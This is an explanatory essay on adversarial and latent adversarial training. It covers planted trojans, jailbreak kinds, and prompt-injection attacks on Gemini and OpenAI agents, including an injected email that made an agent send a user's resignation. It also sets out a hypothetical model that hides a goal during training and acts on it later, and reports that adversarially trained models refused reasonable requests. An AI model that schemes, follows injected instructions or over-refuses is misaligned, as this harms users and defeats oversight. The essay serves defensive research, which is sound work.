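# Adversarial and latent adversarial training as ways to change behavior that ordinary training never elicits

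## Why does ordinary training leave some behaviors untouched?

Adversarial training and latent adversarial training are methods for changing how a neural network behaves in situations that its ordinary training does not include. Researchers have tried both methods on chatbots and image classifiers, against prompts that get around a model's safety training and against hidden behaviors that appear only under some rare condition. These methods are needed because ordinary training directly corrects only what a network does on its training inputs. It affects behavior on other inputs indirectly, and sometimes not at all.

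### Parameters, losses and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, the pixels of a photograph or pieces of text, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs numbers that represent a label or the next word. The multipliers and offsets are the network's parameters, or weights, and even a fairly small language model has several billion of them. The intermediate results are called hidden activations. They vary with the input, while the weights change only during training.

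Training needs a measure of how badly the network did on an input, called the loss. For an image classifier, the loss is high when the network gave the right label a low probability. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. If the slope for a weight is 5, raising the weight by 0.01 adds about 0.05 to the loss, so the weight should go down. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight a small multiple of its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats, often many thousands of times. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the calculation, and without it training networks of this size would be impractical.

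The loss that developers minimize is an average over inputs. Write θ for all the weights together and ℓ(x, θ) for the loss on a single input x. Over N inputs, the training loss is

L(θ) = [ℓ(x₁, θ) + ℓ(x₂, θ) + … + ℓ(x_N, θ)] / N

L is an average over N inputs, so its gradient is the average of the N separate gradients. In practice, each step estimates this gradient by averaging over a random batch of inputs. The weight updates therefore depend on the training distribution, meaning which inputs the model trains on and how often each appears. An input that makes up a thousandth of that distribution gets a thousandth of the weight in the average, and an input outside the distribution contributes nothing to the gradient.

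After learning to predict text, chatbots are trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People, or a second model that imitates their judgments, score the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are averaged over both the prompts and the answers the model happened to give, so raters cannot mark down an answer that never came up.

### Behaviors that depend on a condition

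A trigger is a feature of the input or situation that switches on an otherwise absent behavior, called the payload. A trigger and payload deliberately trained into a model form a backdoor, or trojan. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted eight trojans in an image classifier. Four were triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel patch added to the picture, and the other four by a natural feature that some photographs already contained. The payload was a randomly chosen wrong label. They also planted trojans in a text classifier, each by repeating one mislabeled passage 250 times in the training data. Someone who tested either classifier on inputs without the triggers would have had little reason to suspect a trojan.

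A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Usually nobody planted the weakness it exploits. Casper and colleagues list several kinds, including persuasive text, requests to play a character, languages that are rare in the training data, encoded messages and pictures made of typed characters. Image classifiers have an older counterpart, the adversarial example, which is an image that looks ordinary to a person but that the classifier labels wildly wrong. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* traces these examples to the property that makes networks trainable. The loss has a slope with respect to each pixel as well as each weight, so an attacker can calculate how to alter the picture much as a developer calculates how to alter the network.

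Developers look for such failures by red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. If the search finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the model has no such failures or the search missed them. Researchers therefore often test remedies on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. The classifiers with eight trojans are model organisms, so the experimenters know all the triggers and can check each one after training.

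### A gate that opens only for the trigger

A very small network shows how a payload can sit out training. Let a detector produce the number a, which is 0 on inputs without the trigger and 1 on inputs with it. The detector feeds a gate:

g = ReLU(10a − b), with b = 9

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The harmful output is y = v × g, where v starts at 5. Any output above zero is bad, so the loss is y²/2. Training can change b and v but not the 10.

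| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Detector a | 0 | 1 |
| 10a − b | −9 | 1 |
| Gate g | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful output y | 0 | 5 |
| Loss y²/2 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Gradient on v | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient on b | 0 | −25 |

The gradient on v is y × g. When the trigger is absent, both factors are zero, and a small change to v would not affect the output. A small change to b would not affect it either, because 10a − b is far below zero, where ReLU is flat. Training on a billion such inputs would therefore leave b at 9 and v at 5. The loss would be zero throughout, as it would be for a network with no payload.

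Training on one input that contains the trigger can shut the gate. With a step size of 0.1, each weight moves by a tenth of its gradient in the downhill direction, so v falls from 5 to 4.5 and b rises from 9 to 11.5. At that value of b, the gate stays shut even when the trigger is present, though most of the payload is still behind it because v has hardly changed. If the trigger occurs in a fraction p of training inputs, the average gradient on v at the start is 5p, which is 0.05 when one input in a hundred has the trigger and 0.000005 when one in a million does. A rare trigger therefore leads to a weak correction, which may add up over a long run, and a trigger that never appears leads to none.

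Unlike the network in this example, real networks use the same weights for several tasks, so training on one kind of input can change what happens on another. Suppose the example network also uses v in an everyday task, where v multiplies a feature equal to 1 and the right answer is 2. The loss on that task is (v − 2)²/2. Its slope at v = 5 is 3, and training on the task alone lowers v to 2. This shrinks the payload by more than half, even though the trigger never appears. But if the right answer were 8, training would raise v to 8 and make the payload worse.

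The detector and the threshold b can also drift by accident, so that the gate opens for more or fewer inputs than before. Many training recipes reduce every weight slightly at each step, so v shrinks whether or not the gate opens. The payload can therefore change even if the trigger never occurs in training, but only as a side effect of training for something else. Casper and colleagues saw both useful and unwelcome side effects, including cases where further training without the trigger made a language model more responsive to it under certain settings.

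### What does access to the weights buy?

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for advanced AI. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers who are optimistic about controlling such systems, base their case on developers' ability to see and change everything inside a network. Belrose (2023) named this the white box argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Parents and dog trainers work on a brain from outside, with rewards and examples, whereas a developer can read and overwrite any number in a neural network with almost no effort. Gradient descent makes full use of this access, and Belrose calls it "almost impossible to trick". If a network were secretly planning to kill its users, the plan would enter into the calculation of the gradient but do nothing to improve the network's score. Since gradient descent tends to favor the simplest solution that scores well, Belrose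 expects training to make the plan less likely. Belrose and Pope's essay "AI is easy to control" repeats the argument and adds that developers have full control over an AI's "sensory environment". Unlike a psychologist studying a person, they can run an experiment, reset the system's memory and run it again.

Other work supports parts of this case. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, argues that white-box access permits stronger attacks and more thorough tests than querying a model from outside. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* concludes that, under ordinary supervised training, it is close to impossible for part of a network to steer the gradients to protect itself. Its author tried and failed to build small examples by hand, but acknowledged that this might reflect a lack of ingenuity. Both points help the optimists most when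 the unwanted behavior is active during training.

Sceptics accept that developers have this access but reply that training applies pressure only where a behavior is elicited. The gate in the example survives without any trick because ordinary inputs produce no gradient against it. Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, raises a harder case, in which an unwanted goal is active throughout training. Suppose a capable network has a goal unrelated to human welfare and has worked out that it must score well for now, so it gives good answers in training. Samin argues that gradient descent will improve its skill at scoring but leave the goal unchanged, since a wide range of goals would lead to the same score. The network might act on the goal only on what Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls "dangerous inputs", contexts where going rogue successfully is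 a real option. Developers can imitate such contexts in training, but supplying a real one would be rash. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, doubts that controlling the inputs helps much once a system can reach new ideas by thinking, as a person does lying in bed. Belrose replied in the comments that developers can cut such reasoning short or roll the system back to an earlier state. Byrnes was writing mainly about future systems that learn as brains do, and found much of the optimists' case plausible for systems trained like present language models.

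In "AI is easy to control", Belrose and Pope argue that jailbreaks are not evidence that AI is hard to control, because they "are themselves an AI control method": a user who jailbreaks a chatbot is controlling it. Belrose's earlier essay had attributed jailbreaks to a lack of robustness rather than of alignment, since even the best people can be manipulated, and had warned that too much hardening might teach a model to treat its users as enemies. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Byrnes's post that a developer who wants a model never to produce racist text, whatever the input, has failed if a user can get some with slight pressure, even if that user is controlling the model. Marks seems right about this. Belrose and Pope's argument also assumes that a person picks the prompt to get a particular result, so it doesn't cover triggers that nobody picked, such as a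 date or a sign that no one is checking the output.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a dormant circuit puts a network at any disadvantage during training. In the gate example it doesn't, so a preference for simple solutions does nothing to remove it. In a large network, the circuit takes up weights that other tasks could use, so there is probably some pressure against it, but we can't estimate the strength of that pressure from a toy example. A complicated behavior is also unlikely to lie entirely beyond the gradient's reach. Writing malicious software, for example, takes skill that must come from circuits training has exercised. But the same circuits also write honest software, so training tends to preserve them. Only the switch that triggers the malicious behavior, which can be small, has to stay inactive throughout training.

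If training never opens the gate, one remedy is to open it deliberately, though critics doubt that anyone can do this for every rare trigger. Adversarial training (AT) searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves (in the example, an input with a = 1) and trains it to behave well on them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) has an adversary perturb the model's hidden activations while the model trains to behave well regardless. These perturbations may open the gate even if no input contains the trigger.

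## How does red-team-driven adversarial training work, and how far do its gains carry?

Both steps of adversarial training, the search for failures and the training on them, appear in a single objective that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote for image classifiers:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(x + δ, θ) ]

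As before, θ stands for the weights and ℓ for the loss on one input. δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. In most work on images, S contains only changes too small to alter what a person sees in the picture. The inner maximum is the loss on the worst input the attacker can reach from x. The outer minimum is over the weights, and makes this worst-case loss, averaged over the training inputs, as small as possible. If the attacker may change nothing, the objective reduces to ordinary training.

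Madry and colleagues justify the outer step with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization. For smooth losses, a small step down the gradient at the worst input also lowers the worst-case loss, even though changing the weights may make a different input the worst one. The theorem assumes that the search has found the true worst input, which is hard to guarantee in a large network, but the worst-case loss they could measure still fell consistently in their experiments.

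### One round by hand

The gated network in the previous section is small enough to train this way by hand. Suppose the attacker can set the detector's output a anywhere from 0 to 1. The loss is zero up to a = 0.9, where the gate starts to open, and climbs to 12.5 at a = 1, so the inner step returns a = 1. The outer step then trains on that input and, as before, leaves b at 11.5 and v at 4.5.

In the second round, the attacker finds no input in S that opens the gate. Even at a = 1, the gate receives 10 − 11.5 = −1.5, so the loss is zero on every input in S and the weights stop changing. But if a real input contains an unusually strong version of the trigger, with a = 1.2, the gate receives 12 − 11.5 = 0.5 and opens, and the harmful output is 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25. If S had extended to 1.2, the attacker would have found this input in the second round, and one more training step would have shut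 the gate on it.

A search can also miss inputs that are in S. Image attacks usually start from an ordinary picture and follow the slope of the loss uphill. In the gated network, an attacker who starts at a = 0 has no slope to follow until a passes 0.9. Ordinary training misses the payload because of the same flat stretch. To find it, the attacker has to get near the trigger by luck or already know roughly where it is.

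### Why is text harder to search than pictures?

Language models take in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can't change a token slightly, the way they could brighten a pixel by one percent. Gradients still hint at which token to swap, but the attacker has to try each swap to see its effect. A list of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token passages.

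Attacks on text are also harder to judge than attacks on images. Imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat don't change its correct label, so the attacker knows the label in advance. In text, changing one word can make a harmless sentence harmful, or the reverse, so a person or another model has to judge each candidate.

Researchers who train language models this way have therefore relied on people, a second language model, or slow token-by-token optimization to produce the attacks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses token-by-token optimization in a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). Its attack, GCG, edits a prompt to raise the probability that the model starts to comply with a harmful request. Against a model with 7 billion parameters, GCG takes about 20 minutes per prompt on one high-end processor. R2D2 trains on 8 prompts at each of 500 steps,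 so optimizing every prompt from scratch would take more than 1,300 hours of processor time.

To avoid this, Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 prompts throughout training. At each training step, it draws 8 of them at random, improves each with five GCG steps against the current weights, and trains the model on the results. The weights change only a little between training steps, so a prompt from an earlier step is usually a good place to resume the search. Every 50 training steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The run took 16 hours on eight processors.

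The training loss has three parts:

L = −log(1 − p) − log r + L_chat

p is the probability the model assigns to the compliant reply that GCG targets, and r is the probability of a fixed refusal. As p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the first term falls from 2.3 to 0.1. L_chat is the ordinary loss on a set of everyday conversations. Without it, the model could keep the other two terms low by refusing everything. After training, GCG succeeded in 5.9% of attempts, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model in the comparison.

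### Redwood's injury classifier

Two years earlier, the AI safety organization Redwood Research had tried adversarial training on text, with people as the main attackers. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) focused on settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, and used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no character was injured.

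A language model trained on fan fiction proposed the fourth sentence. A second model, a classifier with 304 million parameters, scored how likely the sentence was to describe an injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. A sentence that described an injury counted as a failure if the classifier let it through. Adversarial training applied only to the classifier.

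Redwood attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it on the results. First, contractors wrote stories by hand and watched the classifier's score as they typed. They could submit a story if it scored below 0.05 and they thought it contained an injury, which produced about 1,500 training examples. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased those stories, and the team kept the 12,500 paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. In the last round, contractors produced about 4,900 examples by rewriting stories with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements, starting with those that would lower it most. The tool gave contractors some of the guidance that a gradient gives an automated search, but they still had to judge whether the story contained an injury.

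Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors using the tool took 13 minutes on average to find a failure before the training and 26 minutes after it. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though with so few attempts the true increase could be anywhere from a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. The classifier was still far from highly reliable, since at 26 minutes per failure, one person with the tool would find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

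On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Ziegler and colleagues had people label about 100,000 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two after it. Much of this low miss rate came from a strict threshold, under which the system discarded any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This also removed a quarter of the harmless sentences, but raters thought the stories read about as well as before. When a classifier misses only two cases in 2,447, showing an improvement by random sampling would take far more labels than the team had.

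Redwood Research's opinion of the project fell over time. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team wrote that they had wanted a system that never produced an injury, as far as they could tell, and that they "fell well short of that target". Random sampling still turned up failures, and so did deliberate attacks, including some blatant ones. Redwood also added a note to its original announcement saying that its tone had been "overly positive". The team did not think they had shown the method to be hopeless, since poor choices in their training process could explain the results. The small classifier also had limited reading comprehension, so a larger one would probably have done better.

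The contractors' attacks in the paper made the final classifier look safer than it was, which bears on every later result. Most of their attacks on it were borderline, and the worst in a sample of ten only implied that a character's father had died, while a similar sample against the original classifier included the explicit loss of a hand. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, with different tricks, they got plain descriptions of injury past the final classifier.

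### Attackers that learn

AI developers now use adversarial training mainly against prompt injection. An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email, often reads material its user did not write. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in that material, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. For example, an outsider might send an email that makes the agent forward private messages.

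*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks. The team generated many fictional conversations in which the user has revealed something private, such as a passport number, and Gemini uses a tool, such as an email reader. Automated attackers searched for injected text that would make Gemini send out the private detail. A language model then wrote thousands more injections, using the successful ones as examples. To get training responses, the team gave the model the same attacks with a warning in the prompt, and kept only responses in which it ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini to imitate these responses and also used reinforcement learning.

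OpenAI has gone further by also training the attacker, a language model that learned through reinforcement learning to hijack the agent in the company's web browser (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Before settling on an injection, the attacker can test it in a simulator, see how the agent reasoned and what it did, and revise the text. In one case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent on the attacks that worked against it at the time and released the new version to all users. The company published no attack success rates from before or after this training.

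A defender trained against fixed attacks may learn to resist those attacks and little else. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a defender trained alone soon gave almost no harmful answers to the fixed attacks but failed to generalize to outside tests. When they trained the attacker and defender together, the defender improved more slowly but ended up more robust, because each improvement forced the attacker to look for new attacks.

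OpenAI's GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, July 2026) applies this idea on a much larger scale. Its training started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. Each round gives one of several defender models an ordinary agent task, such as searching the web or writing code. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to leak data, and a place to insert text, such as a single search result. It can try drafts on the defender before submitting one. Automatic checks reject any attack that a real outsider could not carry out. The defender then continues its task with the injected text in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task, and reinforcement learning updates both.

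With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle into a narrow range of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. Once the attacker, GPT-Red, was complete, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, the production model it wanted to protect. OpenAI had already used earlier, weaker attackers in the same way to train several previous models.

### Old attacks, fresh attacks and new kinds of attack

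A model can improve against known attacks, new attacks from the same kind of attacker, and kinds of attack absent from its training. The first improvement is the easiest to get. Google DeepMind tested two models on 1,799 prompts containing injections it had optimized against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, even though they involved tools that the training had left out.

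Shi and colleagues note that stopping there would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness. They then ran their automated attackers against Gemini 2.5 itself, so that the attackers could adapt to it. The percentages below show how often the attackers succeeded in stealing a passport number. The adversarial training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| How the attacker searches | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
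|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes many variants and keeps the most promising | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| One model writes and another suggests improvements | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random tokens, kept if they help | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but the drop varied widely between attacks. Training almost completely stopped the attacks that rely on strings of random tokens. Attacks in ordinary language remained much more successful. The best of them still worked more than half the time with email and nearly always with the calendar, and an attacker would simply use that one. The calendar results as a whole do not show that the training failed to carry over to a new tool, since the success rates of the other two attacks fell more there than with email.

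OpenAI reports much better results against new attacks. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 in a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, with tasks and goals that differed from those in training, and fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. OpenAI's summary of the work, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), gives a failure rate of 0.05% for direct injections, where the attacker writes to the model as its user and tries to override the developer's instructions. On one class of direct injection that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

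GPT-5.6 did less well on tests that OpenAI had deliberately made hard. The company held out the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's injections, one dataset from each area of use, and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Wallace and colleagues point out that ambiguous cases and grading errors keep any model from a perfect score, but the gap between these results and a failure rate of 0.05% is far too large for those problems to explain fully. A robustness figure depends heavily on who chose the attacks and how. GPT-Red had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6 during the test, but a successor trained against GPT-5.6 would be harder to resist.

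There is less evidence on whether the gains carry over to new kinds of attack, and it is less encouraging. R2D2 made its model more robust to every attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried, but it helped least against those that least resembled GCG, including two in which a language model writes the prompts. They concluded that developers may need to train on several different attacks. Redwood's results show some carry-over between related methods. Training the classifier on hand-written stories and paraphrases made it slower to break with the rewriting tool, even before the training data included examples made with the tool. Google DeepMind used the same attack algorithms for training and testing, so its figures don't measure robustness to other kinds of attack. Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training may offer some protection against unknown attacks, but an "unquantifiable" amount.

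OpenAI does report one test with attacks from a different source. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set written for the public contest, after a hand check removed one grading error. But people wrote those attacks in 2025 against older models, and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6. The test therefore resembles Google DeepMind's replay of old injections, which made Gemini 2.5 look much stronger than it proved to be against attackers who could adapt. Other developers of defenses have made the same mistake. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to the defense beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

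### What does each round buy?

The practical case for adversarial training is that each round makes the next failure harder to find. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and hopes to find attacks before outsiders do. The company can inspect its models' weights and private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see, and can use far more computation than most of them. Belrose's argument about developers' access is most convincing here, because the access that lets a developer correct a failure also helps the developer find one.

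Redwood's doubled search times support the argument about cost, and Google DeepMind's figures support it in a different way. In five of the six comparisons in the table, the attacker still found an injection that worked against Gemini 2.5, but those injections worked in a smaller share of conversations than the ones used against Gemini 2.0. The attacker needed more queries to find its best injection in only one of the five. The lower success rate matters to someone who sends one malicious email to thousands of people, but less to someone with a single target who can keep trying. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to produce.

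Adversarial training also did worse than at least one simpler defense, a warning in the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information cut the success rate of the strongest calendar attack to 10.8%, while adversarial training alone left it at 94.6%. Combining them reduced it to 6.2%. But users sometimes want an agent to share private information, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning would work less well in more complicated situations. They recommend adversarial training as one layer of protection among several.

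The loss of usefulness from adversarial training seems manageable. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on a test of conversation and general knowledge, against 6.5 for a comparable model without adversarial training. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both say that their models' general abilities did not suffer. However, a model can start to refuse reasonable requests. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 without letting it reason privately before answering, it complied with only 53% of such requests. Private reasoning raised this to 94%.

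The method can't correct a failure that the search never finds, unless training on some other failure happens to correct it too. Ziegler and colleagues write that adversarial training works if the attacks "sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs". For prompt injections, a good search has a lot of information to guide it. An injection that almost succeeds often raises the probability of the action the attacker wants, and GPT-Red often had access to such probabilities and could use them to improve its next draft. People also know roughly what an injection looks like, so they can tell an automated attacker where to start.

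A backdoor may offer neither kind of help. If the trigger is an arbitrary phrase and the model behaves normally until the whole phrase is present, the attacker can't tell which wrong guesses are close. This is the same problem as the flat stretch in the gated network, except that the attacker has 10⁹⁰ possibilities to search instead of a single number to increase. Even an attacker as strong as GPT-Red could search for a long time without finding a failure, which would leave the training step with nothing to correct.

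## How does latent adversarial training work?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the attacker's job easier by letting it edit the model's hidden activations directly. Developers can use it when the attacker can't find an input that triggers a bad behavior. LAT grew out of a more general proposal in which the attacker only has to describe a dangerous input.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

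A model might behave badly only when it reads news from ten years in the future. An attacker can guess that such a trigger exists but can't write the news accurately in advance. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that in cases like this the attacker should provide a description of the input instead of the input. Hubinger (2019) built a training scheme on this suggestion in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* and called these descriptions pseudo-inputs. The scheme is "relaxed" in the mathematical sense of loosening the rules of a search to make a solution easier to find.

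The scheme penalizes unacceptable behavior, not poor performance, so a model may make honest mistakes or fail to do anything interesting. Christiano set two conditions for pseudo-inputs. If any pseudo-input makes the model behave unacceptably, the attacker must be able to find one that does easily. A good model must also be able to behave acceptably on all of them. "An input that contains a certain phrase" can meet the second condition, but "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone" can't, because it assumes the bad behavior in advance.

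Hubinger preferred to allow any description and to weight it by how likely it is to come true. The penalty is roughly

max over α of [ P(α) × P(bad | α) ]

Here α is a description, P(α) is the chance that an input fitting it appears when the model is in use, and P(bad | α) is the chance that the model then behaves unacceptably. Suppose the description is "the input reports an event from 2040", such inputs have a 20% chance of appearing, and the model would misbehave on half of them. The penalty is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Descriptions that assume bad behavior no longer give a safe model a large penalty, because P(bad | α) is 1 but P(α) is tiny.

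P(bad | α) is hard to estimate because nobody can run a network on a description. Hubinger proposed that an overseer, such as a person who can consult the model, judge from the network's internals how it would behave. The scheme therefore depends on tools for understanding those internals, and Hubinger thought it was unlikely to work without them.

### Jermyn's Surgeon

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed a form of relaxed adversarial training that does not require understanding the model first. A change to the network's hidden activations stands in for the missing input. The model being trained, called the Agent, processes an ordinary input. Its adversary, called the Surgeon, then looks for an edit to the Agent's activations, such as adding 5 to one of them, that makes the output as bad as possible. Training then updates the Agent's weights so that it does better despite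 the edit.

If the trigger is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved, an attacker who works with inputs would have to solve the puzzle, whereas the Surgeon only has to find the switch inside the Agent that the solution would flip. Jermyn compares the edits to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can make the Agent "think" of hurting people even when the input is harmless, and training can then build in safeguards against acting on it.

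Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be a simple program. It could follow the gradient of the loss with respect to each activation, or try random edits and keep those that raise the loss. If the Surgeon were a capable neural network, it might have unwanted goals and train the Agent to share them.

The Surgeon also needs limits. If the aim is a language model that never outputs the word "kill", an unrestricted Surgeon can always win by pushing the final layer toward that word. Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it edit perhaps 10% of the activations in any other layer, and capping the size of each edit. A commenter objected to the cap because a network might represent the trigger as one very large activation, which small edits couldn't imitate. The Surgeon would then need to find many small edits to earlier activations that add up to a large one, which might be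 as hard as finding the trigger. The commenter proposed a total budget instead, which the Surgeon could use for a few large edits or many small ones. Researchers now use this kind of budget in LAT.

Jermyn did not expect LAT to fix a model that was already skilled at deception, since such a model might have scrambled its internals too thoroughly for the Surgeon to manipulate. Training would have to start early, while the switch between good and bad behavior was still easy to find. Another commenter doubted that editing activations selectively is any easier than searching for inputs. How much easier it is depends on where the adversary edits the activations and how large the edits can be.

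### One round of training

Casper and colleagues write the method as a small change to the objective for adversarial training. Choose a layer and split the network there into two functions. The first, f, turns the input x into the activations at that layer, and the second, g, turns those activations into the output. The adversary adds a disturbance δ between the two:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

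As before, ℓ is the loss, and y is the right output. The length of the disturbance, ‖δ‖, is usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The perturbation bound ε is the greatest length the adversary may use. Adversarial training uses g(f(x + δ)) instead, so the two methods differ only in where the disturbance enters.

A round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a batch of inputs up to the chosen layer, which gives f(x).
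2. Add a small δ, run the rest of the model, and use backpropagation to find how the adversary's score changes with each entry of δ. The weights stay fixed.
3. Move δ a short way in the direction that improves the score. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Keep δ fixed and update the weights by gradient descent, so that the model gives the right output despite the disturbance.

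Steps 2 and 3 are called projected gradient descent, and the shrinking is the projection. For example, if δ has entries 3 and 4, its length is 5. Under a bound of 2, the projection scales the entries down to 1.2 and 1.6.

This search takes much less computation than a search over text. Activations vary continuously, so one backward pass computes which way to move every entry of δ, and the adversary can move them all at once. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical recipe: 16 steps of projected gradient descent with a bound of 6.0, then four weight updates, with training lasting 500 steps.

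Casper and colleagues disturb the activations during training to activate circuits that a trigger or jailbreak might activate later. The method helps to the extent that the disturbances activate the same circuits as the trigger or jailbreak would. Nobody disturbs the activations once the model is in use, and the method is not meant to defend against someone who could.

### Away from a good answer or toward a bad one

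The objective above is untargeted, because the adversary only tries to make the right output less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for language models, in which the adversary aims for a particular bad output ỹ:

Untargeted: choose δ to maximize ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y)

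Targeted: choose δ to minimize ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

In both versions, the weight update then trains the model toward y. The choice of adversary matters because a model can fail in more than one way. Suppose a user makes a harmful request, to which the right response is a refusal, and the adversary can choose between two disturbances:

| Disturbance | Chance of refusal | Chance of harmful answer | Chance of gibberish |
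|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| A | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| B | 30% | 65% | 5% |

An untargeted adversary picks A because it makes a refusal least likely, so the model trains on a state in which it would otherwise have produced gibberish. A targeted adversary picks B, so the model trains on a state in which it would otherwise have given the harmful answer. If only two outputs were possible, the two adversaries would make the same choice.

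To use a targeted adversary, developers need examples of the bad output. For their work on jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues had one language model write harmful requests, a second answer them and a third refuse them. Their adversary raises the probability of the harmful answer while lowering that of the refusal, and the weight update does the reverse. If nobody has foreseen the bad output, developers have no examples of it and have to use untargeted LAT or guess at a target.

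The adversary can also target behavior other than harmful answers. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses 66 statements about personality traits, and its adversary looks for disturbances that make the model respond out of character. Earlier LAT work on refusals used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples. The hope is that a model that keeps its character under disturbance will also behave well in harmful situations that its training never included.

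### The gate with a disturbance inside

In the gated network, the harmful output y is the gate's output multiplied by v, which starts at 5. Suppose every training input lacks the trigger, so the gate is shut. The adversary may add up to 0.4 to the gate's output:

y = v × (gate + δ) = 5 × (0 + δ)

The loss y²/2 is then 12.5δ², and its slope with respect to δ is 25δ. If the adversary starts at δ = 0.01 and uses a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies δ by 3.5, so δ goes to 0.035, then 0.12, then 0.43, and the projection cuts it back to 0.4.

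At δ = 0.4, the harmful output is 2. The gradient on v is the output times the disturbed gate value, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 1, v falls from 5 to 4.2, which is 0.84 times its old value. Each further round multiplies v by 0.84, as long as the adversary reaches δ = 0.4 again. After 20 rounds, v is about 0.15. With the smaller learning rate of 0.1, which shut the gate in the earlier example, this would take a little over 200 rounds. The training data never contained the trigger. If the trigger appears later, the gate still opens, but the harmful output is about 0.15 instead of 5.

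One step of adversarial training, by contrast, shut the gate but left most of the payload in place, so an unusually strong trigger could still produce an output of 2.25. After LAT, the same trigger produced about 0.46.

LAT works this well here only because the adversary adds the disturbance in the right place. The table shows what happens if it adds the same 0.4 elsewhere.

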